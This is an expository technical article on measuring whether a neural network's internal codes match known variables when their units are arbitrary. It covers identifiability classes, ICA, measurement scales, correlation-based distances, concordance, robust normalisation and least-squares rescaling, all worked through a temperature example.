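# Comparing learned representations with known variables when scale and shift are arbitrary

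## Why a learned variable is fixed only up to scale and shift

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, and the numbers it computes on the way sometimes track a quantity that people can measure themselves, such as a date or a temperature. Researchers compare these internal numbers with the measured quantity to find out what the network has learned. The internal numbers have no stated unit or agreed zero, so they can track temperature closely and still look nothing like degrees. This is an old measurement problem, and statistics, psychology and machine learning all have methods for it. The methods differ mainly in which changes to the numbers count as only a change of units.

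Take a network that predicts a city's electricity demand from the date, the wind and the cloud cover. Nobody gives it a thermometer reading, but temperature drives demand, and after training one of its internal numbers, u, rises and falls with the temperature outside. On a day of 25 °C it stands at 0.4. The next layer multiplies u by a weight w and adds a constant c. Now replace u by au + b, where a is any number except zero and b is any number at all, and give the next layer the weight w/a and the constant c − wb/a. It then computes

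(w/a)(au + b) + (c − wb/a)

= wu + wb/a + c − wb/a = wu + c,

exactly as before. With w = 3 and c = 2, for instance, the original layer turns 0.4 into 3.2. Choose a = 10 and b = 20 and the internal number becomes 24, the weight 0.3 and the constant −4, and 0.3 × 24 − 4 is 3.2 again. The next layer has absorbed the change. Since every prediction stays the same, so does every error on the training data, and collecting more data cannot help, because the two networks also agree on all the days nobody has recorded yet.

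The argument holds only if the next layer is free to adjust. If the network first sets all negative values of u to zero, as many networks do, the next layer can still undo a positive change of scale, but not a shift or a change of sign. Many training procedures also penalise large weights. The penalty is lower for some values of a than for others, so it determines a scale, but that scale is unrelated to Celsius.

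### What identifiability means

The *representation* of an input is the set of numbers a model computes internally for it, and a *code* is one coordinate of that representation, such as u. The *reference variable*, or ground truth, is the known quantity we compare the code with, here the temperature.

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) calls a model identifiable if different parameter settings always produce different distributions of observations. Otherwise, data can't fully determine the parameters. One of the paper's examples of a non-identifiable model is a simulated coin. A computer draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ and reports heads if the number is above zero. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 therefore gives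 the same chance of heads as a mean of 50 with a standard deviation of 100, and no number of tosses could distinguish them.

Hardly any neural network meets that standard, so researchers relax it. A representation is *identified up to a class of transformations* when the data and the training objective fix it except for an unknown transformation from that class. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) apply this condition to the whole path from the true variables z to the codes ẑ, requiring that ẑ = h(z) for some h in the class. By the absorption argument, the class for u contains at least every map of the form aT + b. Proving that it contains no other maps requires assumptions about the data and the model.

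### Seven classes of ambiguity

The examples below use temperature T and humidity H. Each row gives codes that would count as a correct recovery if that row's class of transformations were left undetermined.

| Class | Codes that count as correct |
|---|---|
| Shift only | T − 15 |
| Positive scale and shift | 1.8T + 32 |
| Scale of either sign | −0.1T |
| Permutation with rescaling | 3H, −0.2T |
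| Rotation (T and H with mean 0 and variance 1, uncorrelated) | (T + H)/√2, (H − T)/√2 |
| General affine | 2T + H + 5, T − 3H |
| Any invertible function of each variable | T³, e^H |

The classes allow roughly more freedom from top to bottom, but a class does not always contain the one above it. For example, cubing the temperature changes only one variable but is not an affine transformation, and a rotation by 45 degrees is affine but cannot be produced by transforming each variable separately.

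A learned variable's shift is arbitrary when only differences between its values affect the output. For example, a language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score, then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Adding 7 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. For the same reason, *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) describes each token's vector by its difference from that of one arbitrarily chosen token.

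In educational testing, both the scale and the shift of a person's estimated ability can be arbitrary. In an item response model, the chance that a person answers question j correctly is a given function of βⱼ + αⱼz, where z is the person's unobserved ability. *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions* (Cui and Xu, 2026) describes how these quantities can change without affecting the distribution of answers. For a single ability, replacing z by (z − μ)/h, adding αⱼμ to each intercept βⱼ and multiplying each slope αⱼ by h leaves that distribution unchanged. If the testers also require that higher ability never lowers the chance of a correct answer, h must be positive. Learned reward functions, which score an agent's behaviour, have this ambiguity and some others.

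#### Independent components and rotated factors

Independent component analysis (ICA), a method for separating mixed signals, cannot determine the scale or sign of the signals it recovers. If two people talk in a room with two microphones, each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, and ICA has to find both the voices and the weights. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, point out that multiplying a voice by any nonzero number has no effect on the recordings if the weights for that voice are divided by the same number. A loud voice far away and a quiet one nearby can therefore give the same recording. The usual convention is to give every source a variance of 1, which fixes the scale but still allows multiplication by −1. In their demonstration, the recovered signals had reversed signs.

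The method also cannot determine which voice is first, because the recording is a sum and the order of the terms doesn't affect a sum. The voices are therefore identified only up to permutation and rescaling. Neural networks have a similar ambiguity. As Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) note in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the network's parameters but not its function.

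Factor analysis, an older relative of ICA, determines its factors only up to a rotation. It explains many observed variables x by a few hidden factors s, through x = As plus noise, and the standard version assumes that the factors are Gaussian, uncorrelated and of unit variance. For two factors the joint density is then proportional to exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotating the factors therefore leaves their distribution unchanged, and if A is adjusted to compensate, the distribution of the data is unchanged too. Hyvärinen and Oja avoid this ambiguity by assuming that the factors are not Gaussian. Two independent uniform variables, for example, fill a square, and most rotations change a square because it has corners. Mixing the variables turns the square into a parallelogram whose edges point along the columns of A.

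ICA leaves scale undetermined, while factor analysis does not, even though its ambiguity is much larger overall. *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (2022) attributes this difference to how each model treats the distribution of the hidden variables. Factor analysis fixes that distribution in advance as a standard Gaussian, so only changes that preserve it can go unnoticed, and stretching does not preserve it. ICA leaves the distributions of its sources free, so rescaling them can go unnoticed. The class of ambiguity therefore depends partly on the modeller's assumptions.

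#### Language models and nonlinear methods

For language models the central result is that of Roeder and colleagues. Write f(x) for the vector a model computes from the text so far and g(y) for its vector for the token y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). Take two tokens A and B and divide their probabilities. The normalising sum cancels, and the logarithm of the ratio is

(g(A) − g(B))·f(x).

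Suppose a second model, with vectors f′ and g′ of the same length M, assigns the same probabilities everywhere. Its version of this expression must then have the same value for every text and every pair of tokens. If the differences g(A) − g(B) for M pairs form the columns of a matrix L, and L′ is the corresponding matrix for the second model, then L′ᵀf′(x) = Lᵀf(x). When both matrices are invertible, f′(x) is a fixed invertible matrix times f(x). This invertibility condition, called diversity, requires at least M + 1 possible outputs. The proof also covers image classifiers, with class labels in place of tokens. The map between the two models is linear, which is an affine map with no shift. *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (Mikulasch and Zenke, 2026) proves recovery up to affine transformations for models that learn by predicting their own future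 representations.

Without the diversity condition, the representation can vary in more ways. Marconato and colleagues consider models whose token vectors differ from one another in only some directions. Suppose f(x) has three coordinates and the token vectors differ only in the first two. The third coordinate then never affects a probability, so it can take any value. Their theorem, which also covers models of different widths, guarantees the linear relation only for the part of the representation that affects the output.

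The last row of the table comes from nonlinear problems. If the observations are an arbitrary smooth function of the hidden variables, independence alone is not enough to separate the variables, and further structure is needed, such as dependence over time. Even with such structure, Hyvärinen and colleagues explain, each variable can be recovered only up to an unknown function of itself. In the simplest models only its square is recoverable, so −5 and 5 cannot be distinguished. Morioka and Hyvärinen (2024), in *Causal Representation Learning Made Identifiable by Grouping of Observational Variables*, instead use observations that fall into known groups, such as one group per sensor, and recover causally related variables up to their order and an invertible function of each.

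Sometimes more than scale and shift remains undetermined. In Cui and Xu's item response models with several abilities, setting the means to 0 and the covariance to the identity still leaves a rotation. If the distribution of abilities can also take any shape, a small extra ambiguity remains for almost every setting of the parameters. This ambiguity shrinks faster than any inverse power of the number of questions, so it hardly matters on a long test.

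### Interval scales

Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone interpreted neural networks. In the 1930s a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years debating whether human sensation can be measured, and ended in disagreement. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, responded by classifying scales by the transformations that preserve them. An interval scale allows replacing every value x with ax + b. Centigrade and Fahrenheit temperature are his example, and calendar dates are another. Stevens considered a statistic appropriate for a scale if it is invariant under those transformations. Correlation is appropriate for an interval scale, but the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, is not. For the temperatures 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 °C it is 0.35, and for the same temperatures in Fahrenheit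 it is 0.19.

Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, formalized the idea by defining a numerical statement as meaningful if every permitted change of scale leaves its truth or falsity unchanged. "Today is twice as warm as yesterday" is not meaningful in this sense, because it is true of 30 °C and 15 °C but false of the same temperatures in Fahrenheit, where 86 is about 1.46 times 59. A statement about a ratio of differences is meaningful, because the shift cancels in each difference and the scale cancels in the division. For example, the step from 20 to 30 °C is twice the step from 15 to 20 °C, and in Fahrenheit the same steps are 18 and 9 degrees.

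Whether an arithmetic operation is meaningful depends on the claim it is used to make. It is meaningful to say that January was warmer on average than February, even though averaging involves addition, because the claim is either true in both Celsius and Fahrenheit or false in both. It is not meaningful to say that the temperatures of two days add up to more than that of a third, because the answer can depend on the scale. If the days are at −5, −3 and −6 °C, the claim is false in Celsius, since −8 is less than −6, but true in Fahrenheit, since 23 + 26.6 is greater than 21.2.

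The same reasoning applies to learned codes, except that a can be negative. Stevens's a is positive in the temperature examples, but a network may as easily have learned coldness as warmth. A negative a preserves ratios of differences but reverses the order, so nobody can tell from a higher code whether today is warmer or colder until someone has checked the direction. Suppes and Zinnes warn that nobody can determine the scale type from a list of numbers alone. Likewise, a column of codes is not enough to determine which class of transformations is allowed, because that depends on the model and how it was trained.

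### The same answer every time, or the right one

The theorem of Roeder and colleagues relates one trained model to another, while the ICA result relates the recovered signals to the voices in the room. According to *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024), identifiability theory usually refers to the second kind of relation, between what a model learned and the variables that produced the data.

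*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) defines the two properties separately. A model is *statistically* identifiable up to a class of maps if, for any two ideal training runs with representations f and f′, some map h in the class brings h(f′) within a tolerance ε of f. It is *structurally* identifiable if, for every ideal run, some h in the class brings h(f) within ε of the true variables u. Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, at least when the maps in the class cannot stretch distances without limit, because runs that are all close to the truth are close to each other. The reverse does not hold. For example, every copy of the electricity network might learn how warm the air feels, a blend of temperature and humidity, because that is what makes people switch on the air conditioning. The copies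 would agree perfectly even though none of them contained a code for temperature.

Nelson and colleagues also measured agreement between pairs of real models. For two separately trained copies of the small language model Pythia-160M, they computed the average distance between the two representations as a fraction of the representation's diameter. The distance was 0.219 when they allowed only a reordering of coordinates, 0.150 with a rotation and a common scale, and 0.131 with any linear map. For two copies of the image classifier ResNet-18, the corresponding figures were 0.382, 0.206 and 0.175. How well two networks agree therefore depends a good deal on which transformations are allowed. For the Pythia pair, ICA closed a quarter of the gap between reordering and rotation without reference to the other model.

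None of these figures measures whether either network is right. To conclude that consistent networks have recovered the true variables, Nelson and colleagues have to assume that those variables are independent and not Gaussian, and that the process generating the data stretches and squeezes distances only mildly. Whether these assumptions hold does not depend on how well a network is trained. When the reference variable is known, however, one can compare a network with it directly, provided the measure is suitable.

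### What a measure should ignore

Suppose theory determines a variable only up to a class G of transformations, and suppose that G is a group, meaning that undoing or combining its transformations always gives another transformation in G. Two networks whose codes differ by a transformation in G are equally correct. The difference between them is an accident of training, so a measure should give both the same score. If the codes differ by a transformation outside G, they cannot both be correct. Otherwise each would be a G-transformation of the true variable, and undoing one and applying the other would turn the first code into the second by a transformation in G. A measure should therefore not give both codes a perfect score.

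A measure should therefore ignore exactly the transformations that the identification result leaves open. If it ignores fewer, it gives low scores to networks that have learned the variable, and if it ignores more, it gives high scores to networks that have not. Joshi and colleagues find both errors among the standard scores. Larger samples do not fix these errors, because they come from a mismatch between the transformations a score ignores and those the identification result leaves open. The mean correlation coefficient, which pairs each variable with one code, gives a lower score to a correct but mixed representation, whereas R² from a linear regression on all the codes cannot distinguish a mixed representation from a separated one.

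For most networks in use, nobody has proved which class of transformations remains undetermined. The researcher therefore has to choose one, and that choice defines what counts as having learned the variable. Someone who only wants to know whether temperature can be recovered from the code can reasonably ignore more transformations than someone who wants to read temperature values directly from it.

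Five readings from the electricity network make the stakes concrete.

| Temperature (°C) | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned code | −1.1 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The root-mean-square difference between the codes and the temperatures depends mostly on their units. It is the square root of the average squared difference between each code and its temperature. Here it is about 21, which is more than the range of the temperatures, even though multiplying the codes by 10 and adding 20 gives 9, 16, 21, 24 and 30, all within a degree of the temperatures. Recording the temperatures in Fahrenheit would raise the difference to 69. A code that is 20 every day has a difference of only 7.1, so it scores better than a code that follows the temperature closely.

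A measure can also be too permissive. Mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, stays the same under every invertible transformation, as Mikulasch and Zenke stress in their discussion of training objectives. For these five days, any five different numbers in any order would count as a perfect match, because some invertible function maps them to the temperatures. Comparing rank orders is stricter, but it would still accept the codes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100.

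If only scale and shift are arbitrary, the right measure lies between these. It should give u, 10u + 20 and −u the same score, and any nonlinear transformation of u a worse one. The codes in the table are slightly nonlinear. Equal steps of 5 degrees correspond to steps of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6 in the code, and no choice of scale and shift will make those equal.

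## Standardising both variables before measuring their distance

One way round the problem of units is to give both variables the same ones. *Standardisation* subtracts a variable's mean μ and divides by its standard deviation σ:

z(X) = (X − μ)/σ.

The result has mean 0, standard deviation 1 and no unit. The five temperatures have a mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 7.07 °C, so the 30 °C day becomes 10/7.07 = 1.41. (Variances here are sums of squared deviations divided by the number of days, not by one less.)

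Now replace X by aX + b. The mean becomes aμ + b and the standard deviation |a|σ, so

z(aX + b) = (aX + b − aμ − b)/(|a|σ) = (a/|a|) z(X).

Standardisation removes the shift b and the size of the scale a, but it keeps the sign of a, so a negative a still reverses the variable. In Fahrenheit, the warmest day is 86, which is 18 above the mean of 68. Dividing 18 by the standard deviation of 12.73 gives 1.41 again.

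| Temperature (°C) | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised temperature | −1.41 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Standardised code | −1.54 | −0.56 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 1.40 |

The mean squared difference between the last two rows is 0.016, and no change of units can alter it.

### From distance to correlation

That number is a disguised correlation. Pearson's correlation r is the average product of two standardised variables, and the average square of a standardised variable is 1. Expanding the square gives

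mean of (z(X) − z(Y))² = 1 + 1 − 2r = 2(1 − r).

For the electricity network, r is 0.992, so the mean squared distance between the standardised variables, 2(1 − r), is 0.016. Programs that search long time series for repeated patterns use the same identity. *Matrix Profile Goes MAD* (2020) gives the distance between two standardised stretches of length ℓ as √(2ℓ(1 − r)). The algorithm computes this from means, standard deviations and one dot product, without standardising either stretch.

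The identity also has a geometric interpretation. Subtracting the mean from the five temperatures gives the coordinates of a vector in five-dimensional space, with one axis per day, and doing the same with the codes gives a second vector. The formula for r divides the dot product of these vectors by the product of their lengths, so r is the cosine of the angle θ between them, as van Dongen and Enright (2012) point out in *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations*. Here the angle is 7.2 degrees. Uncorrelated variables are at right angles, and a variable and its negative point in opposite directions.

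Dividing each centred vector by its length leaves two vectors of length 1, whose tips are √(2(1 − r)) apart. That distance is at most 2, so halving it gives a measure between 0 and 1:

D = √((1 − r)/2) = sin(θ/2).

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call this the *Pearson distance* in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, where they use it to compare learned reward functions. Van Dongen and Enright call the same quantity the correlation distance, while Solo (2019), in *Pearson Distance is not a Distance*, uses "Pearson distance" for 1 − r.

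D is 0.063 for the network. Uncorrelated variables are 0.707 apart, and a variable and its negative are 1 apart. The square root spreads out the high correlations, so r = 0.9 gives a distance of 0.22 and r = 0.99 gives 0.07.

D is zero only when the standardised variables are identical, which means that one variable is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. *Ten quick tips for getting the most scientific value* uses the example of Celsius and Fahrenheit to explain that r, likewise, tests only for a relation of scale and offset. But r can stay high when the relation is curved. The cubes of the five temperatures, for example, have a correlation of 0.964 with the temperatures themselves, or a distance of 0.135. The value of r also depends on how widely the temperatures range.

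### Why the square root matters

A distance should obey the triangle inequality, meaning that going from X to Z directly is never longer than going through Y. The Pearson distance obeys it because it is half the straight-line distance between unit vectors, and straight-line distances obey the inequality. Gleave and colleagues prove the same for random variables, with expectations in place of averages over days. Strictly, D is a *pseudometric*, since two different variables can be at distance zero. We want that here because Celsius and Fahrenheit should be at distance zero.

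The simpler quantity 1 − r violates the triangle inequality. Suppose three centred variables have vectors that lie in a plane at 0, 30 and 60 degrees. The outer two have a correlation of cos 60° = 0.5, so 1 − r is 0.5 between them. Each neighbouring pair has a correlation of 0.866, so the two steps through the middle variable are 0.134 each and total 0.268, which is less than the direct distance. The Pearson distance D satisfies the inequality here, with 0.5 for the direct route and 0.259 + 0.259 = 0.518 through the middle variable. The quantity 1 − r fails because it equals 2D², and squared distances can violate the inequality even on a straight road, where two steps of 1 km cover 2 km but 2² is more than 1² + 1². Solo's counterexample uses two variables that both equal a third plus noise, with the noise in one tending to offset the noise in the other. It covers angles up to 45 degrees between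 the third variable and each of the others, so the failure isn't confined to unusual cases.

The inequality is useful when the reference variable is hard to measure and an easier proxy is available. Gleave and colleagues make this argument for rewards, and it also applies to thermometers. Suppose a rooftop sensor has a correlation of 0.98 with the official weather station, measured over a few weeks that represent the year well. Its Pearson distance from the station is 0.1. If the code also has a correlation of 0.98 with the sensor, then even without comparing the code with the station directly, we know that their distance is at most 0.2 and their correlation is at least 1 − 2 × 0.2² = 0.92. Adding up values of 1 − r instead would give an invalid lower bound of 0.96 on the correlation.

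The LessWrong post *when is correlation transitive* shows that if X has correlation a with Y, and Y has correlation b with Z, the correlation between X and Z lies within √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) of ab, and both ends of that range are attainable. For two correlations of 0.98 the lower end is 0.921, so using the Pearson distance loses almost nothing. For weak proxies, such as two correlations of 0.7, the third correlation isn't even guaranteed to be positive. Its expected value is the product, 0.49, if the three variables are otherwise random in direction, but the actual value can be lower.

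Factor analysis has the same problem when the factor is unobserved and the proxy is its best linear predictor. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (2026) shows that if the predictor's correlation with the factor is 0.707, two constructions of the factor that fit the model equally well can be uncorrelated. To guarantee a correlation of at least 0.8 between any two constructions, the predictor's correlation with the factor would have to be about 0.95.

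### When the sign is arbitrary

Multiplying the network's code by −1 changes r to −0.992 and raises the Pearson distance from 0.063 to 0.998, nearly the worst possible value. This large distance is appropriate only if the theory fixes the sign. ICA leaves the sign open, so the score should use |r|, as is standard in research on identifiability. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026), for example, reports the average absolute correlation between matched coordinates. In a worked case from Joshi and colleagues, a variable contributes 1 to this average whether its correlation is 1 or −1.

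If the theory fixes the sign, a flip is a real error, and taking the absolute value hides it. For example, reversed ability scores from an exam would rank the weakest student first, and a reversed reward function would favour the worst behaviour.

Replacing r with |r| in the Pearson distance gives a distance that ignores sign, equal to the smaller of the distances to the code and to its negative. This version meets Van Dongen and Enright's conditions, so it obeys the triangle inequality. So does their own choice, √(1 − r²), which is the sine of the angle. The two distances are on different scales (0.063 and 0.125 for the network), so their values can't be compared directly. However, 1 − |r| violates the triangle inequality. In *Quasi-triangle inequality for absolute correlation distance*, Dubrovskiy (2022) gives the example of vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, where the direct distance between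 the outer two is 1 but the detour through the middle one is 0.586. He also proves that the direct distance is never more than twice the detour.

*Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (2026) studies hidden variables whose scales change from one domain to another. It proves that they can be recovered up to order, scale and a sign that may differ between domains. The sign ambiguity between domains disappears if all the scalings within each domain have the same sign. Whether the sign can differ affects how to compute the score. Suppose a code equals the temperature in one city and minus the temperature in another, and both cities have the same weather with a mean of 0 °C. The correlation over all the data is 0, although |r| is 1 in each city. If the theory allows a separate sign for each city, the score should be the average of |r| over the cities. If it allows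 only one sign overall, the 0 is correct, because the code means different things in different cities.

### When only the scale or only the shift is arbitrary

Standardisation removes both shift and scale, but sometimes only one of them is arbitrary. If zero has a fixed meaning, as it does for rainfall, the mean should not be subtracted. *Cosine similarity* is the correlation formula without the centring, so it is unaffected by positive scaling but not by shift. It would be a poor choice for the temperature code, whose zero is arbitrary. The cosine similarity is 0.33 with the temperatures in Celsius and 0.18 with them in Fahrenheit.

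For positive quantities, another option is to take logarithms, which turn an unknown scale factor into an added constant. A typical case is estimating depth, the distance to each point in a photograph, because a small scene nearby can look just like a large one far off. *Towards Robust Monocular Depth Estimation* (Ranftl, Lasinger and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier error measure that adds a constant to the logarithm of every predicted depth, chosen to minimise the squared error. The best constant removes the average difference between the predicted and true logarithms, so the remaining error is the variance of that difference, up to a factor of one half.

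If only the shift is arbitrary, the variance of the difference X − Y can measure their distance, because adding a constant to either variable leaves it unchanged. Suppose a second thermometer reads 13, 18.5, 22.5, 28 and 33 on the five days. The differences from the true temperatures average 3 degrees and have a standard deviation of 0.3. *Agreement coefficients for continuous variables* (Vallejos, 2026) describes the Bland–Altman method as the most frequently used technique in medical research for comparing two instruments. The method reports both the mean difference, which is the bias, and the standard deviation, which indicates how much the differences vary around it.

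Someone who relies on that thermometer needs to know about the 3 degrees, and r can't tell them. Lin's concordance coefficient can. Lin introduced it in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility* (1989) to measure how closely pairs of readings follow the 45-degree line through the origin, where the two readings are equal:

ρ_c = 2s_XY / (s_X² + s_Y² + (X̄ − Ȳ)²).

Here s_XY is the covariance, s_X² and s_Y² are the variances, and X̄ and Ȳ are the means. Vallejos explains that the concordance equals r multiplied by a factor that is 1 when the means and standard deviations agree and smaller otherwise. A thermometer that always reads 5 degrees too high has a correlation of 1 and a Pearson distance of 0, but its concordance is 100/(50 + 50 + 25) = 0.8. A thermometer that reports Fahrenheit when Celsius is expected has a concordance of 0.07. *Maximum Agreement Linear Predictors*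 (2023) defines the coefficient for two variables in the same units, so there is no point in applying it to an internal code. It suits a network's final output, where the units are part of the task.

A score that ignores scale can miss most of the failures in depth estimation. In *What the Averages Hide*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested 11 recent models that estimate depth in metres on 4,406 images of everyday scenes. They ran some models both with and without camera data, making 18 evaluations in all. They counted an image as a failure if fewer than half of the estimated depths were within a factor of 1.25 of the true values. In 78.8% of the failures, the structure of the scene was intact and only the scale was wrong. A scale-free score would have passed these images, even though a robot could drive into a wall 1 m away if it estimated the distance as 5 m.

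Jiang and colleagues also distinguish a model that makes every scene too small by the same factor from one that makes some scenes too small and others too large. A single correction fixes only the first model, but rescaling each image separately gives both the same score. Standardising each image or city separately likewise gives every group its own scale and shift, which is more freedom than one arbitrary unit for the whole variable allows.

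### Outliers and other choices of unit

The standard deviation squares each value's deviation from the mean, so one outlier can determine the unit in which all the other values are measured. Adding a sixth day at 20 °C, on which the network's code jumps to 10, lowers the correlation from 0.992 to 0.17, even though the first five days are unchanged. In a less extreme case from Vallejos, strong noise in 1% of an aerial photograph's pixels reduces its correlation with the original to 0.959, and noise in 25% reduces it to 0.458.

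Other definitions of the centre and the unit also remove shift and positive scale. Ranftl and colleagues subtract the median and divide by the mean absolute deviation from it. Min–max scaling subtracts the minimum and divides by the range. The table shows how the sixth day changes each of these units and a fourth, the median absolute deviation. The last column gives the spread of the standardised codes over the five ordinary days, divided by the spread of the temperatures standardised in the same way. Before the outlier, this ratio was between 1.00 and 1.09 for every method.

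| Unit | Code, five days | Code, six days | Spread of ordinary codes relative to temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.71 | 3.78 | 0.18 |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | 0.58 | 2.13 | 0.25 |
| Median absolute deviation from the median | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Maximum minus minimum | 2.1 | 11.1 | 0.19 |

Min–max scaling does about as badly as the standard deviation, because its unit depends only on the extremes. The mean absolute deviation is only slightly better. Its centre, the median, moves only from 0.1 to 0.25, but the outlier still enters the average that sets the unit. Of the four, only the median absolute deviation keeps the ordinary days on roughly the right scale. The 2(1 − r) identity holds only for the standard deviation, so distances computed with the other three units do not translate into correlations.

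The gain from robust methods varies a great deal in practice. When Ranftl and colleagues trained depth models with different error measures, the validation error on 3D films was 1.679 with squared error and a least-squares fit, and 1.650 with absolute error and their robust standardisation. This improvement of under 2% reflects changes to both the error measure and the standardisation. The difference can be larger in evaluation. *SpatialArena* (2026) found that aligning depths by least squares raised the measured error of two models by 55 to 59% compared with a robust fit.

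Ranftl and colleagues also dropped the largest 20% of errors in each image, because they argued that faults in the reference data should never influence training. If the thermometer is reliable, the same step would delete the network's own failures. Using a robust unit without trimming leaves the sixth day visible at 13.9 units from the median, so someone can find out whether the sensor or the network went wrong.

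### Codes that barely vary

A constant variable has a standard deviation of zero, so it can't be standardised and its correlation with any other variable is undefined. A nearly constant variable can be standardised, but the result can be misleading. Suppose another of the network's codes is 0.5 every day apart from rounding error, with values of 0.4999, 0.5000, 0.5000, 0.5000 and 0.5001. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the tiny standard deviation turns these into −1.58, 0, 0, 0 and 1.58, and their correlation with temperature is 0.89.

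With more days such a coincidence becomes unlikely, but the noise still dominates. If a code consists of a signal with standard deviation s plus independent noise with standard deviation n, the noise multiplies the signal's correlation with temperature by s/√(s² + n²). Noise as large as the signal reduces a perfect correlation to 0.71, and noise ten times as large reduces it to 0.10. Standardisation gives the code unit variance whether it carries temperature or rounding error, so the variance of the standardised values cannot distinguish the two.

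A small standard deviation alone is not a reason to discard a code, because the unit is arbitrary and the next layer may multiply the code by 10,000. The decision should depend on the size of the variation compared with the noise, which one can estimate from the numerical precision of the computation or, if the network has a random component, by running it repeatedly on the same input. Many programs instead add a small constant to the standard deviation before dividing. This prevents division by zero but makes the result depend on the code's units again. With a constant of 0.001, a faithful code whose standard deviation is 0.0001 has a standardised spread of 0.09 instead of 1 and looks like a poor match for the temperature.

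## Fitting the best scale and shift

Standardisation converts both variables to a neutral unit, whereas *optimal rescaling* leaves the temperature T in degrees and converts only the code u, using the straight line su + t that best fits T. The usual method is least squares, which chooses the scale s and shift t that minimise the mean of (su + t − T)².

For any given s, this mean is smallest when the errors average zero, so t must be the mean of T minus s times the mean of u. Only the deviations from the means then matter, and the mean squared error becomes

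s² var(u) − 2s cov(u, T) + var(T).

Here var is the variance and cov, the covariance, is the average product of the two variables' deviations. Completing the square gives

var(u) × (s − cov(u, T)/var(u))² + var(T) × (1 − r²).

The second term doesn't depend on s, and the first is zero when s = cov(u, T)/var(u). So the best fit has an error of var(T)(1 − r²), and dividing by var(T) gives 1 − r².

In the electricity network, the covariance is 5, the variance of the codes is 0.508, and their mean is 0. The best scale is therefore 5/0.508 = 9.84, and the best shift is 20.

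| Temperature (°C) | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted temperature | 9.2 | 16.1 | 21.0 | 23.9 | 29.8 |
| Error | −0.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 | −1.1 | −0.2 |

The root-mean-square error is 0.89 °C. Its square, 0.79, is 1.6% of the temperatures' variance of 50, so r² is 0.984. This is the R² of a regression on one code, and R² has the same meaning in a regression on many codes.

For these data, the standardised distance from the previous section, 2(1 − r), is 0.0158, and 1 − r² is 0.0157. They differ by (1 − r)², which is tiny for a close match but grows as the match gets worse.

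| r | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − r² | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2(1 − r) | 0.02 | 0.20 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

If the code is uncorrelated with temperature, the best scale is 0. The fit then predicts the mean temperature every day, and the error equals the variance of the temperatures. Standardisation can't shrink the code this way because it holds the code's variance at 1, so the code's irrelevant variation adds to the error. If the correlation is negative, the best scale is negative, which undoes the reversal. If the theory fixes the sign, the fit should allow only s ≥ 0. The best scale for a reversed code is then 0, and its normalised error is 1.

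### Why the error needs a denominator

An error of 0.89 °C is small when the temperature ranges over 20 degrees, but in a greenhouse where the standard deviation is 0.5 °C, predicting the mean every day would give a smaller error. The same error also becomes 1.6 if the temperatures are recorded in Fahrenheit. Dividing the mean squared error by the variance of the reference temperatures accounts for their spread and makes the result independent of the units.

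The denominator matters even more if both variables can change scale. Suppose we choose s, t, p and q to minimise the mean of (su + t) − (pT + q), squared. Setting s and p to 0 and t equal to q gives an error of zero for any code and any temperatures. Even if both scales must be nonzero, dividing them by 1,000 cuts the root-mean-square error from 0.89 to 0.00089 without improving the match. Least squares avoids this collapse by keeping the reference variable fixed, and standardisation avoids it by holding both variances at 1. Distances between reward functions need a similar safeguard when computing them involves searching for the nearest equivalent function.

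If we keep the code fixed and fit the temperatures to it, the best line is 0.1T − 2 and the error is 0.089 in the code's units. We need to normalise this error because a network could make it arbitrarily small by learning smaller codes. Dividing by the variance of the codes gives 1 − r² again, so the normalised error is the same whether we fit the temperatures to the code or the code to the temperatures.

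### Which variable to fit to which

The slopes are not the same in both directions, however, and they aren't reciprocals either. Predicting temperature from the code gives 9.84 degrees per unit. Predicting the code from temperature gives 0.1 units per degree, which would imply 10 degrees per unit. The product of the two regression slopes is

cov(u, T)/var(u) × cov(u, T)/var(T) = r²,

here 0.984. The slopes are reciprocals only if the correlation is perfect. Otherwise each regression pulls its predictions towards the mean, because that reduces the squared error. The fitted temperatures have a standard deviation of r times the true one, which is 7.02 instead of 7.07 °C in the example but would be only half the true one if r were 0.5.

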